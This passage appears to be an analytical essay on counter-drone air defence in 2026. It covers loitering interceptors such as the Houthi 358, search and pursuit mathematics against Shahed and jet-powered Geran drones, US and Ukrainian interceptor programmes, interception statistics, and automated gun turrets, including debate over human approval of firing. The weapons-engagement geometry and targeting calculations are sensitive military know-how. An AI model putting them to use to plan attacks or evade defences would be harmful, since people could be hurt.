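A radar transmits, so enemy aircraft can detect, locate and bomb it. A group such as the Houthis, facing an air force that can do this, has good reason to want a missile that works without one. TWZ makes this case for the 358 missile, arguing that a crew could send several to an area where drones or helicopters are likely to fly, without needing advanced sensors elsewhere to guide them. Even the possibility that a few are circling would complicate an opponent's planning.

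The targets came in small numbers. The Atlantic Council's *How the Houthis' strikes on US MQ-9 Reaper drones serve a wider regional agenda* describes the Houthis' main tactical aim as blinding US surveillance, which is a reason to shoot down one valuable drone at a time. The 358's design also seems to predate mass drone raids. Fenix Insight's *Project 358 Loitering Surface-to-Air Missile* reports that Iran developed it from an anti-helicopter missile, which was based on an anti-tank missile. One-way attack drones are now among its listed targets, but the US Navy was seizing 358s almost three years before Russia launched its first Shahed at Ukraine.

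The clearest example of a searching interceptor came from the Houthis, who lacked radar they could operate safely and wanted to hit a few slow aircraft. Their case counts against the claim that growing attack numbers push defences towards machines that roam and search, and gaps in radar coverage explain it much better. Both explanations could still apply in Ukraine if Russia used mass raids to destroy Ukrainian radars, because the defenders would then have the Houthis' problem with far more targets.

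### How much sky one drone can search

Whether uncued search would help against a mass raid depends on how much sky an interceptor can look at. A drone that can detect a target up to a certain distance on either side sweeps a strip of sky twice that wide as it flies:

area swept per hour = 2 × detection range × speed

SkyFall says its narrow-angle lens can detect a Shahed at up to 800 metres. A drone with that detection range flying at 200 kilometres an hour sweeps 2 × 0.8 × 200 = 320 square kilometres an hour. MaXon gives its interceptor a working radius of 30 kilometres. A circle of that radius has an area of about 2,830 square kilometres, and searching it once would take nearly nine hours. In the 70 minutes it can stay up, MaXon's drone would cover 13% of the circle.

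The formula overstates how much a drone with a fixed nose camera can search, because it assumes the drone can see to both sides. A fixed camera sweeps a strip only as wide as its picture. With a 60-degree field of view and the same 800-metre range, the strip is 800 metres wide, half what the formula assumes. With a 16-degree field of view, it is about 220 metres wide.

| Sensor and flight speed | Area swept per hour | Time for one pass over the circle |
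|---|---|---|
| 0.8 km range on both sides, 200 km/h | 320 km² | 8.8 hours |
| 0.8 km range, fixed 60-degree camera, 200 km/h | 160 km² | 18 hours |
| 0.8 km range, fixed 16-degree camera, 200 km/h | 45 km² | 64 hours |
| 2 km range on both sides, 200 km/h | 800 km² | 3.5 hours |
| 5 km range on both sides, 200 km/h (invented radar) | 2,000 km² | 1.4 hours |
| 40 km range on both sides, 800 km/h (invented fighter radar) | 64,000 km² | 2.7 minutes |

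Differences in altitude make detection even harder, and the calculation leaves them out. A drone patrolling at 1,000 metres with an 800-metre detection range cannot detect a Shahed passing directly overhead at 2,000 metres.

#### A target that does not wait

A Shahed does not stay in the circle for nine hours. If it flies through the middle, it is out the other side in about 19 minutes. A better question, then, is how likely the searching drone is to come within range of it during those 19 minutes. During the Second World War the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out a simple answer for the US Navy's submarine hunters. If the searcher moves about at random:

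chance of detection = 1 − e^(−S ÷ A)

A is the whole area, and S is the area the searcher sweeps while the target is there. Because the Shahed is moving too, S depends on the speed of the two aircraft relative to each other, which averages about 246 kilometres an hour over all directions. At that speed, S is about 128 square kilometres in 19 minutes, and the chance of detection is 4.4%.

Sixteen drones searching independently would have about an even chance of finding the Shahed, and reaching 90% would take more than 50. Keeping sixteen in the air through an eight-hour night would take 112 flights of 70 minutes each. A drone that found the Shahed would then have to catch it with only a small speed margin.

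A cue greatly shortens the search. With a radar position ten seconds old, the Shahed is somewhere in a circle with a radius of about 500 metres. This circle has 1/3,600 of the area of the 30-kilometre one, so at the same sweep rate the search takes about nine seconds instead of nearly nine hours. It takes somewhat longer in practice because the Shahed keeps moving. Even with a poorer cue, with an error of one kilometre, the drone needs only about 35 seconds.

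Ground radar is also much better at searching than a drone with a camera. The detection unit that MaXon has tested out to 16 kilometres covers about 800 square kilometres and rescans the area every few seconds. A drone sweeping 320 square kilometres an hour needs two and a half hours to cover the same area once.

#### Patrol lines

Defenders can do better by guarding a line that attackers must cross. A drone flying up and down a stretch of the line guards, at best:

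length guarded = 2 × detection range × √(1 + (drone speed ÷ target speed)²)

A drone with a detection range of 800 metres, flying at 200 kilometres an hour, can cover about 2.4 kilometres of a line against a Shahed flying at 185. A 60-kilometre line therefore needs at least 26 drones, compared with more than 50 for a random search of the circle behind it. The real number for the line would be higher because a drone searches some of the same sky twice each time it turns round.

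Patrol lines are most useful where geography or the target narrows the route. Five drones could in theory watch a 10-kilometre gap. But Russian operators can change a Shahed's course in flight, and if they learn where the line is, they can steer around it.

Better sensors help in direct proportion to their range. If they detect targets at 2 kilometres instead of 0.8, the 60-kilometre line needs 11 drones. Extending the range with a narrower lens may not help, because the strip each drone searches gets narrower as the range grows. Flying faster also lets a drone search more sky, but reduces its endurance.

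#### Why the same sums favour an ambush

Suppose an interceptor with the same 800-metre range is searching a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres for a Reaper that is watching one district. In an hour, the interceptor sweeps slightly more than the circle's whole area. Even without counting the Reaper's own movement, it has a 64% chance of finding the Reaper within one hour and a 95% chance within three. A Shahed crossing the middle of the circle leaves it in six and a half minutes, and the interceptor has about a 13% chance of finding it in that time.

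The 358's detection range, speed and endurance are not public, so these figures illustrate the principle but do not predict the missile's performance. A searching missile has many chances to find a large drone that circles for hours, but only one to find an attack drone on its way to a power station. Uncued search therefore suits the Houthis' purpose much better than Ukraine's.

### Roadrunner, Coyote and DroneHunter

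The makers of three American interceptors present them as working from a cue, although the interceptors seem suited to searching for targets themselves. All three carry their own sensors, and at least one version of each can return for reuse.

In December 2023, the American defence company Anduril unveiled Roadrunner, a twin-jet aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. One version, Roadrunner-M, carries an explosive warhead. Anduril's selling point is that crews can launch the aircraft at the first sign of a threat, find out more while it is on its way, and bring it home if the alarm was false.

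An explosive interceptor can be reused only if it did not attack anything, so reuse lowers the cost of false alarms but not the cost of a kill. If four alarms in five are false, a crew that fires an ordinary missile at each uses up five, while a crew with Anduril's reusable Roadrunner uses up one. This is a good reason to launch before anyone is sure what the target is. It is also a reason to keep a person involved, because someone then has several minutes to decide whether to attack or recall the interceptor. Anduril describes Roadrunner as responding to a threat that other sensors have already found. Patrolling without a cue would burn jet fuel on a search that ground radar does better.

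In 2024 the US Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that special operations forces were deploying AI-driven vertical take-off and landing aircraft able to defeat the class of drones that includes one-way attack drones (DefenseScoop, 2024). That description fits Roadrunner-M. The committee's statement supports the claim that such an aircraft reached the field, but it does not include the number of interceptions or how the aircraft finds its targets.

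Raytheon's Coyote began as a small research drone that scientists dropped into hurricanes. The later Block 2 version is a jet-powered interceptor with an explosive warhead. A ground radar detects and tracks the target, the crew launches the Coyote, and its own seeker takes over near the end of the flight. US troops have used Coyotes to defend bases in the Middle East, where attacks have been on a smaller scale than in Ukraine. One US brigade faced more than 170 attacks on its small network of bases in Iraq and Syria during a single deployment, according to the Modern War Institute, and one-way attack drones were the enemy's preferred weapon. Some of those attacks may have involved several weapons, but Russia launched an average of 196 Shaheds a day in the first seven months of 2026.

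The reusable version, Block 3, carries a payload that disables drones without an explosion. In 2021 Raytheon announced that Block 3 had defeated a group of ten drones in a US Army test, and that the team had recovered, refurbished and reflown one of the Coyotes during the same trials. This is the company's account of a staged test, and drones are much easier to find on a test range than over a country at night.

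Block 3 changes the economics more than Roadrunner does because it can attack and still return. An interceptor that can disable several drones in one flight is more useful if it stays in the air, but after the first attack, either a person or the aircraft has to choose the next target. If a radar crew assigns each target, the human role changes little, whereas if the aircraft works through a group by itself, one human decision covers many targets. The announced result does not show which of these happened.

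Fortem's DroneHunter is the least destructive of the three. It carries a small radar, fires a net at an intruding drone and can tow it away. Fortem designed it for places such as stadiums and airports, where shooting a drone down could drop wreckage on a crowd. Because it is meant to remove drones safely, even a single intruder is enough to justify having it. In the company's standard arrangement, ground radars find the drone first, and the DroneHunter uses its own radar to follow and catch it.

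An onboard radar is a step towards searching, because it works in darkness and cloud and measures distance as well as direction. With different software, the DroneHunter could fly patrols using the same hardware. In most places that would be a poor use of it, since one ground radar can cover any site small enough for one DroneHunter to guard.

Outsiders have few ways to check these companies' claims. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, the Pentagon has classified reports from its weapons testing office that used to be public, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked for a justification. Makers usually run the public demonstrations themselves, and they have little reason to show an interceptor searching and finding nothing.

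### Launching from boats

Moving the launch site also lets interceptors reach more of the sky. Ukraine has presented the Katran X1.2, an uncrewed boat that carries AI-guided interceptor drones. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Guided Naval Drone to Intercept Russian Attacks*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the boat "autonomously detects and neutralizes" Shaheds. Software wrote that summary, which doesn't give the date, place or number of any interceptions. The entry is therefore weak evidence that the Katran has shot anything down, though it is reasonable evidence that the boat exists.

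"Autonomously detects" could also mean that the interceptor recognises a Shahed with its camera during the final approach, as SkyFall's does, or that the boat finds one with its own sensors. In neither case would the interceptor have to fly around searching for a target.

A boat is useful even when its interceptors are cued and piloted. Shaheds can approach Odesa over the Black Sea, where crews cannot position trucks. Because the Earth curves, a radar 10 metres above the shore cannot detect a drone flying at 50 metres beyond about 42 kilometres. A boat with a sensor could extend coverage past that limit. Engaging a Shahed 50 kilometres offshore also leaves defenders 16 minutes before it reaches the coast, enough for another attempt.

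Launching from a boat makes the interceptors more mobile but does little to change who selects the target. A crew moves the boat to where the drones are coming from, much as a mobile fire group drives its pickup to a likely flight path. However, the radio link to the boat is more likely to be poor far from shore, and a poor link gives the crew more reason to let the system launch and attack without waiting for approval.

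### The US interest in autonomous air-to-air weapons

In November 2026, the Greek aviation journalist Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reported in *USAF* that the United States was considering autonomous or semi-autonomous air-to-air systems to counter mass attacks by drones and cruise missiles. The source is Senate Report 119-127, which the Armed Services Committee issued on 15 June 2026. The report accompanies the Senate's defence authorisation bill for the 2027 financial year (Bill Sponsor, *S. 4784*).

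The committee wants the Air Force to present a plan by 31 March 2027 for developing and using such systems, with help from its research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. So the November story concerned a five-month-old request for a plan, not an order for a weapon. The phrase "autonomous or semi-autonomous" could cover anything from better terminal guidance to an aircraft that chooses its own targets.

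This case has the most direct link to attack numbers of any here. The committee cites Iran's attack on Israel on 13 April 2024, which used about 300 drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. American F-15E fighters helped defeat it. According to Καραϊωσηφίδης, that night and later fighting showed that interceptor missiles are expensive and scarce, the same limits Ukraine faces. The committee asks the Air Force to look at cheaper weapons and at AI that would assist the crews.

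Those limits do not clearly require machines that search for targets. A fighter carrying eight air-to-air missiles can shoot down at most eight drones before it has to land, even if its crew can see 50 on the radar. Cheaper, smaller weapons would let it carry more. Automation becomes useful once a two-person crew has 30 weapons to assign instead of eight, but the machine would then be assigning them to targets that the radar had already found.

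A fighter with the hypothetical radar in the table above could also sweep the 30-kilometre circle in under three minutes, whereas a drone with a camera needs most of a working day. If a roaming machine ever searches effectively for attack drones, it is more likely to be a fast aircraft with a large radar than a $3,500 interceptor. The aircraft could also supply cues to cheap interceptors below, so they would not need to search.

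The Air Force is already developing aircraft that might do this. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. One of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, completed the programme's first live-fire test in July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Human pilots will supervise the jets at first, and the jets will gradually take on more independent roles, according to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*. In November the Air Force also adopted a new force plan, which Fletcher (2026), in *US Air Force adopts new Force Design focusing on sensors and autonomy*, describes as a shift towards AI, autonomy and integrated sensors.

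Mass drone attacks are only part of the motive. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi told senators that a robot fighter will at some point be better than a crewed one, and the hearing also covered competition from China and the cost of fighters. Colonel John Cummings, who heads the Air Force division for these aircraft, told Defense Daily that a planned successor to the Reaper shares the aim of using autonomy "to reduce the number of humans on the loop". This aim applies to surveillance aircraft as well as fighters, and achieving it would reduce staffing needs even without mass raids.

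Congress's other work on the subject leans towards connected defences. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. A network lets one unit aim its weapon at a target that another unit's sensor has detected. The better the network works, the less often an interceptor has to search for a target on its own. Software on the ground could still choose the targets, as with MaXon's system.

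## Jet-powered attack drones and the limits of the chase

A network that passes on radar data quickly is more useful against fast targets, and in the summer of 2026 Russia's drones became much faster. In May Ukraine was stopping up to about 95% of propeller-driven Shaheds, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026), and Russia responded by shifting production to jet-powered models. Russia launched far fewer drones in July than in May, yet a larger share got through, which makes it possible to examine the effect of speed separately from that of numbers.

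### Three jets in two years

Most of the figures below come from Hindustan Times' *Russia’s new jet-powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*. Defense News' *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid* (2026) gives the Geran-4's speed and reports that Russia has stopped building the Geran-3.

| | Geran-2 | Geran-3 | Geran-4 | Geran-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
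| Engine | Propeller | Jet | Jet | Jet |
| First used | 2022 | 2025 | Later in 2025 | August 2026 |
| Speed (km/h) | 185 | 330 | 350–500 | Up to about 600 |
| Range (km) | Up to 2,500 | 600 | 850 | Up to 1,000 |

The Geran-5 looks more like a small cruise missile than a Shahed, and it can fly at about 6,000 metres. Ukraine's Air Force expects future jet drones to reach 800 to 900 kilometres an hour, though it has not recorded any that fast.

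Ukraine recorded about 180 jet drones in 2025 and roughly 1,400 in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026). Texty's *A war of drones* (2026) reports around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia can make 3,000 a month, but Russia launched more than that in September. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, says the drones go almost straight from the factory to the launcher, so the output estimate is probably too low. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026), Syrskyi had warned that Russia wanted jets to make up half of its strike drones. By late November, jets made up nearly six in ten of all drones launched, including decoys.

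*Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut a mobile fire group's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Speed explains only part of this drop. A Geran-5 is a little over three times as fast as a Geran-2, so a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres would still have 18 seconds to fire if the drone flew low over the truck. The time falls to six seconds only if the drone also passes about 1.4 kilometres away, either overhead or to one side. At an altitude of 3,500 metres, the drone would be out of the gun's range. Because the jets also fly higher, they do not show the effect of speed alone.

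### What the interception rates measure

Two published figures seem to contradict each other. Zhmailo, the analyst writing in Defence24, estimated that interceptors stop about 10% of jet drones. Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine’s hunt for Russia’s jet Shaheds*, reported that a third of jet drones evaded interception in October, so two-thirds were intercepted.

Zhmailo counted only the kills by interceptor drones, about 300, and divided them by all the jets launched, including those that no interceptor crew could reach. In October, Ukraine stopped 66% of jets and 89% of ordinary Shaheds, according to General Staff figures reported by UA.News, but the jet figure also includes those stopped by fighters, missiles, guns and jamming. Zhmailo's estimate seems to date from August, when the Air Force says it stopped about 60% of 2,800 jets, or 1,680. On those numbers, interceptor drones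 made about 18% of the kills. Neither Zhmailo's estimate nor the October figure measures how often an interceptor hits a jet that it chases.

| Month in 2026 | Jets launched | Share stopped, by all means |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 1,500 | About 40% |
| August | 2,800 | About 60% |
| September | Over 3,500 | At most 55% |
| October | About 3,900 | 66% |
| November | 2,809 (probably night raids only) | 73% |

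Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat gave the rates for July and August, and the launches for August and September, in UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*. The September rate uses the 1,935 kills in UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026) and is fairly close to the 57% that Zelensky gave on 28 September. The October launches are inferred, because the General Staff's totals for that month, given earlier, fit its two rates only if about 3,900 of the drones were jets. November's figures come from Owl Insight.

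The General Staff's figures for 22 to 28 November are slightly better than Owl Insight's for the month. UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* reports that Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 jet drones, or 77%, and stopped 91% of the other drones. But 255 jet drones were still not stopped, compared with roughly 70 other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

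These figures suggest that the defence worsened more after May than the monthly totals given earlier indicate. If Ukraine stopped 40% of 1,500 jets in July, about 900 got past, but by Obozrevatel's totals only 442 drones of all kinds did so that month. Ihnat's 40% may be rough, or Obozrevatel may have used a narrower count. Obozrevatel also notes that the Air Force lists the Geran-5 sometimes as a missile and sometimes as a drone, so the percentages for drones may leave out some of the hardest targets.

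Even with these problems, the October comparison is good evidence that speed and altitude matter independently of the number of drones launched. That month, Ukraine's defenders stopped 89% of the slow drones but only 66% of the jets. The defence ministry says Russia sends the jets in small groups, which is not how an attacker would try to saturate a defence. The share of jets stopped also rose between July and October, even though launches more than doubled.

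Defenders need a fighter or a missile to stop a jet-powered drone that a cheap interceptor cannot reach, and Ihnat said that the supply of weapons was not growing. Faster attack drones therefore bring back the shortage that interceptor drones had relieved.

It is unclear why the rate improved. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) attributes the improvement to Ukraine reorganising its interceptor drones. The General Staff instead emphasises fighter aircraft, and credits some of the new interceptors being tested with dozens of kills, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Since Ukraine stopped about 2,600 jet-powered drones in October alone, dozens of kills cannot explain much of the improvement. Fighters and growing experience are more likely explanations.

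### Why a slower interceptor has to start in front

An interceptor can win a tail chase only if it is faster than its target. A slower one has to start ahead of the target, within a certain angle of the target's track:

sine of the largest angle = interceptor speed ÷ target speed

The angle is measured at the target, between its direction of flight and the line from the target to the interceptor. The rule follows from the constant-bearing principle behind proportional navigation. To keep the bearing constant, the interceptor has to match the target's speed across that line, which is the target's full speed times the sine of the angle.

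If a Geran-4 is flying at 450 kilometres an hour and an interceptor can reach only 300, whether the interceptor can catch it depends on the angle between the Geran's track and the line from the Geran to the interceptor. At 30 degrees, the Geran moves across that line at 225 kilometres an hour, and the interceptor has speed to spare. At 42 degrees, it moves across at 300, which the interceptor can only just match. At any wider angle, the Geran gets past, however well the interceptor steers.

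| Target speed | Largest angle for an interceptor at 300 km/h | At 450 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h (Geran-2) | Any direction, including from behind | Any direction |
| 330 km/h (Geran-3) | 65° | Any direction |
| 450 km/h (Geran-4) | 42° | Anywhere ahead |
| 600 km/h (Geran-5) | 30° | 49° |
| 900 km/h (projected) | 19° | 30° |

The angle also changes when the target turns. An interceptor 20 degrees off the track of a Geran-5 can reach it, but if the Geran turns 11 degrees away, the interceptor can no longer reach it.

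Attacking from the front makes the last part of the flight harder. In Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026), an engineer said a head-on attack was the aim with the Geran-5 and called it "a much harder problem to solve". A 300-kilometre-an-hour interceptor and a Geran-5 close head-on at 250 metres a second, so the last 500 metres take two seconds, compared with 16 in the tail chase described earlier. An interceptor that misses cannot turn round and catch up, so any second attempt has to come from another interceptor farther along the route.

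### Radar warning and the cost of a minute

The same rule determines how much warning a crew needs. If the target's track passes to one side of the interceptor, then at the moment the interceptor sets off, the target must be at least this far away:

distance to target = sideways distance to its track × target speed ÷ interceptor speed

If the target's track passes 10 kilometres to the side and the interceptor flies at 300 km/h, the crew must start the intercept while a Geran-4 flying at 450 km/h is at least 15 kilometres away, or a Geran-5 at least 20. If the crew needs a minute to launch and climb, those distances rise to 21 and 29 kilometres. A minute is optimistic for a high target, because reaching 3,500 metres takes 80 seconds at the climb rate used earlier. A Geran-5 flies 13 kilometres in that time. Some interceptors cannot climb that high. *Wild Hornets showcase combat operations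 against jet-powered UAVs*, a Censor.NET report, gives the basic Sting a ceiling of 3 kilometres.

A delay narrows the strip of sky that a launch site can defend. The table assumes that the target flies straight and that the site has a radar with a range of 16 kilometres, like the one MaXon has tested.

| Target and interceptor speed | Strip defended if the interceptor is already at altitude | Strip defended after a one-minute delay |
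|---|---|---|
| Geran-4 at 450 km/h, interceptor at 300 | 21 km | 13 km |
| Geran-5 at 600 km/h, interceptor at 300 | 16 km | 6.5 km |
| Geran-5 at 600 km/h, interceptor at 450 | 24 km | 11 km |

Against a Geran-5, a slow interceptor already in the air covers a wider strip than one that is 50% faster but launches a minute later. Waiting in the air can therefore compensate for low speed, as long as radar supplies the target's track.

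With radar that detects an attack drone at 40 kilometres instead of 16, the slow interceptor with the one-minute delay can defend a strip about 30 kilometres wide. A line of launch sites along a likely route would also allow a second attempt, which a single site cannot.

Acoustic sensors are less useful against jet drones than against Shaheds. Sound takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 kilometres, and in that time a Geran-5 moves 2.5 kilometres, compared with about 750 metres for a Geran-2. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, also believes a silent final approach may let jets get past some of the sensors.

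### Interceptors built for jets

Brave1 is pursuing four approaches, according to LB.ua's *Дикі Шершні заявили про збиття 10 реактивних Гераней-5 новим перехоплювачем Sting S* (2026). The first is a turbojet interceptor, whose engine costs $5,000 to $8,000. The second uses an electric ducted fan, with a motor that costs $500 to $1,000. The third is an electric racing copter that exceeds 450 kilometres an hour. Six companies are working on the fourth, head-on interception, which is the only approach that allows for an interceptor slower than its target. Defenders can afford a more expensive interceptor, since a Geran-5 costs an estimated $115,000, including $40,000 for its Chinese engine.

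Wild Hornets' interceptor for jet-powered drones is the STING S. In September the company claimed ten Geran-5 kills in combat trials, most by operators controlling the drone from hundreds of kilometres away. On 3 December it announced that more were on their way to the army. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first stage of trials is over and limited series production has begun, while preparations for full production continue. The company keeps the drone's speed secret. In March, a representative told Reuters that a faster second-generation Sting was already in use against jets (carried by The Straits Times as *Inside the Ukrainian interceptor drones wanted around the Gulf*). If that was the STING S or an early version of it, the drone took about nine months to go from first use to limited production.

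The basic Sting destroyed more jet-powered drones in September and October than any other interceptor drone, according to official data that Wild Hornets cites. Its published top speeds are 280 to 343 kilometres an hour, and pilots use it on certain stretches of a jet drone's route. This is consistent with the geometry of a chase, in which a slow interceptor can succeed if its crew is in the right place. But Ukraine also has far more Stings than newer models, so the ranking may mostly reflect how many there are.

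The ZIRKA, from the Ukrainian company NOCTIS, first appeared in June 2026 with a claimed top speed of over 340 kilometres an hour, a ceiling of 6 kilometres and 20 minutes of endurance. An upgraded version has since chased down a Geran-5 at about 400 kilometres an hour and 3,500 metres, according to Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026). Militarnyi does not make clear which of the two aircraft was flying at that speed. If the ZIRKA caught the Geran from behind, the Geran was probably flying well below its top speed of 600 kilometres an hour. One kill doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that jet-powered drones are easier to catch during part of their flight than the top speeds in the table imply.

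The ZIRKA's computer is a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist board. It detects targets up to a kilometre away. Once the operator confirms a target, the drone tracks it automatically while the pilot adjusts the closing speed.

Several other fast interceptors exist, but mostly in small numbers:

- SkyFall's JetKiller has shot down a few Geran-5s.
- SPYS, from a Ukrainian subsidiary of the German firm Quantum Systems, can sprint at 600 kilometres an hour and has shot down at least one. The parent company plans to supply tens of thousands, according to UA.News.
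- The Alexa Spatium, a jet interceptor, entered service on 21 August.
- The SBU, Ukraine's security service, has another jet, which has also destroyed a Geran-5.

In October the head of Brave1 said that Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000 new interceptors and that 22 teams were working on high-speed models, as Rannou reports. Even if every interceptor hit, that order would cover only about a quarter of the jet-powered drones Russia launched that month. After a successful test of a new interceptor in September, Zelensky said that some aspects of controlling it still needed work (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*).

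Fast interceptors also need a radio link that works at high speed. In November, new speed restrictions on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service, disrupted jet interceptors and helicopter crews, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed. UA.News reports that the limits grounded 2,000 Bars interceptors. This gives Ukraine another reason to put more of the guidance on board, besides Russian jamming and the number of drones Russia sends.

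### Searching, waiting or launching sooner

The speed of jet-powered drones makes uncued search even less useful than it was against Shaheds. If an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour can see a Geran-5 at 800 metres, it can reach the Geran only from within 30 degrees of the Geran's track. That limits the interceptor to a strip 800 metres wide, and head-on it has about three seconds to react. Watching a 60-kilometre line would take 75 such interceptors side by side, compared with a minimum of 26 for an equivalent patrol against ordinary Shaheds. Fighters can hunt jets over a wide area because they have pilots, large radars and more than enough speed.

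Waiting ahead of a target is more useful than searching for one, but the fastest interceptors cannot stay in the air for long. SPYS is built for sprint speed rather than endurance, and the JetKiller can fly for only 15 minutes. Unlike slower drones, which can wait in the air, they have to take off when radar detects the target. Both kinds depend on good tracks from the ground, so the automatic launch that SkyFall and others are testing would help more against jets than a drone that roamed in search of targets.

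Speed also affects when a person can approve an attack. If choosing a target on a screen takes 30 seconds, a Geran-5 flies 5 kilometres in that time, compared with 1.5 for a Geran-2. A radar that detects drones 40 kilometres away leaves enough time for this, but waiting for the camera leaves much less. At the ZIRKA's maximum detection range of one kilometre, an operator facing a Geran-5 head-on has at most four seconds to confirm the target, even at the original version's top speed. Designers can leave the decision to the machine or, as MaXon does, have the operator approve a radar track.

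## Automated guns, jammers and lasers that stay in place

A jet-powered drone can outrun most interceptors, but it still has to fly to its target, so a defender who knows which bridge or substation needs protecting can put a gun nearby. Ukraine has done this since 2025 with Sky Sentinel, a turret whose computer aims a heavy machine gun, and more than 12 now guard Kyiv. The turrets face the same attacks as the interceptor drones, and their makers have automated most of the gunner's job, but each turret defends only what is close to it.

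### How the turret aims

The gun is a 12.7-millimetre Browning M2, a design about a century old, on a mount that turns full circle. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* describes the sequence. Radar supplies a rough position, the turret's optics find the object, and the software checks that it is a Shahed and not a bird. The software then tracks the drone, works out its speed and path, allows for the wind and calculates how far ahead of it to shoot. That distance is the lead:

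lead = target's speed across the line of fire × flight time of the bullet

A bullet from an M2 takes roughly 1.5 seconds to fly a kilometre. In that time a Geran-2 crossing at 185 kilometres an hour moves 77 metres, and a Geran-5 at 600 moves 250, so the gun has to aim at where the drone will be when the bullet arrives.

If a gunner misjudges the range by 100 metres, the estimate of the bullet's flight time is off by about a fifth of a second, during which a Geran-5 moves more than 30 metres. A soldier in the Sumy region told LB.ua that the turret's laser rangefinder is accurate to between 20 and 50 centimetres. An error of 50 centimetres shifts the aim by less than 20 centimetres.

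Human crews do much of this by eye. The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) follows a three-man mobile fire group with the same model of gun on a truck. "Firing isn't difficult. Making the calculations is," said one of the soldiers, who has about five seconds to engage a drone. The gun fires 500 rounds a minute, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus, so he can fire about 40 in that time.

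Better software cannot prevent every miss. The developers said that a millimetre of play in a moving part could cause an error of tens of metres at a distance. That is plausible, since a millimetre of play 10 centimetres from the pivot moves the aim by 10 metres at a range of one kilometre. Nobody can steer a bullet after it leaves the barrel, whereas an interceptor drone can keep correcting its course until it hits. If a drone starts turning with an acceleration of 1 g just as the gun fires, it will be 11 metres from the predicted spot when the bullet arrives.

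The turret is fairly good evidence that large attacks lead to automation. UNITED24 Media attributes the need for the turret to the scale of Russia's raids, which used 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026. Prototypes were already in combat in May 2025, when nearly all the drones had propellers, so jet-powered drones cannot be the original reason. Jamming does not explain the automation either, because a bullet needs no radio link. But the turret may also have been automated for accuracy, since a computer aims better than a person even at a single drone.

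### Who gives the order to fire

Reports conflict on whether the turret can fire without a person's approval. UNITED24 Media reported in 2025 that once the turret has radar data it does everything, including the shooting, "all on its own". ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, says that a person must authorise the shot. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* reports that Ihnat, the Air Force spokesman, said the turrets can open fire without direct operator intervention. Fakty (2026), another Ukrainian outlet, quotes him from the same broadcast, but the quoted words are about machine vision and human error, so Babel may have paraphrased him loosely.

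Part of the conflict probably comes from the word "autonomous" again. The 2025 article says the turret works by "itself" because no soldier has to aim it, but a soldier may still have to press a button. In UNITED24 Media's later account, an operator monitors the system while the turret aims. The software may well allow both arrangements, as the Phalanx does, and let each unit choose how much to delegate.

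The division of labour between operator and machine is clearer on other Ukrainian turrets. Brave1's turret, which more than ten front-line units were using by May 2026, detects and tracks a drone and calculates its path. The operator then presses a button to confirm the attack, according to Fakty. Obozrevatel reports that the operator of the border guards' turret chooses the type of weapon and opens fire.

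As with MaXon's interceptor, the operator can approve a radar track in advance, so the turret can fire as soon as the drone comes into range. If radar detects a Geran-5 at 16 kilometres, the operator has about 90 seconds to approve the track before the drone is in range.

Crews do not always use the automation they have. RapidRanger, a British launcher that fires short-range missiles from an armoured vehicle, has an automatic mode. An operator in the Kharkiv region told the Ukrainian outlet NV that, after many hours of practice on simulators, he prefers to guide the missile himself. An automatic mode in a weapon's specification is therefore weak evidence of who makes the decisions in combat.

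### What the turrets have shot down

One prototype shot down four Shaheds at the front in 2025, according to Glavcom's *Понад 12 турелей стали на захист Києва*, though DroneXL (2025) cites an officer who put the total at six or more. In 2026 a private air defence crew in the Kharkiv region used a Sky Sentinel to destroy a Shahed and a Zala reconnaissance drone. Ukraine lets companies defend their own infrastructure this way under Air Force coordination.

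On 5 October Ihnat announced that turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including Geran-5s, as The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* reports. He admitted he had been very sceptical. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja ma drony odrzutowe, a Ukraina karabin z „komputerowym okiem”* pointed out that Ukraine had not released the number of kills or any footage of them.

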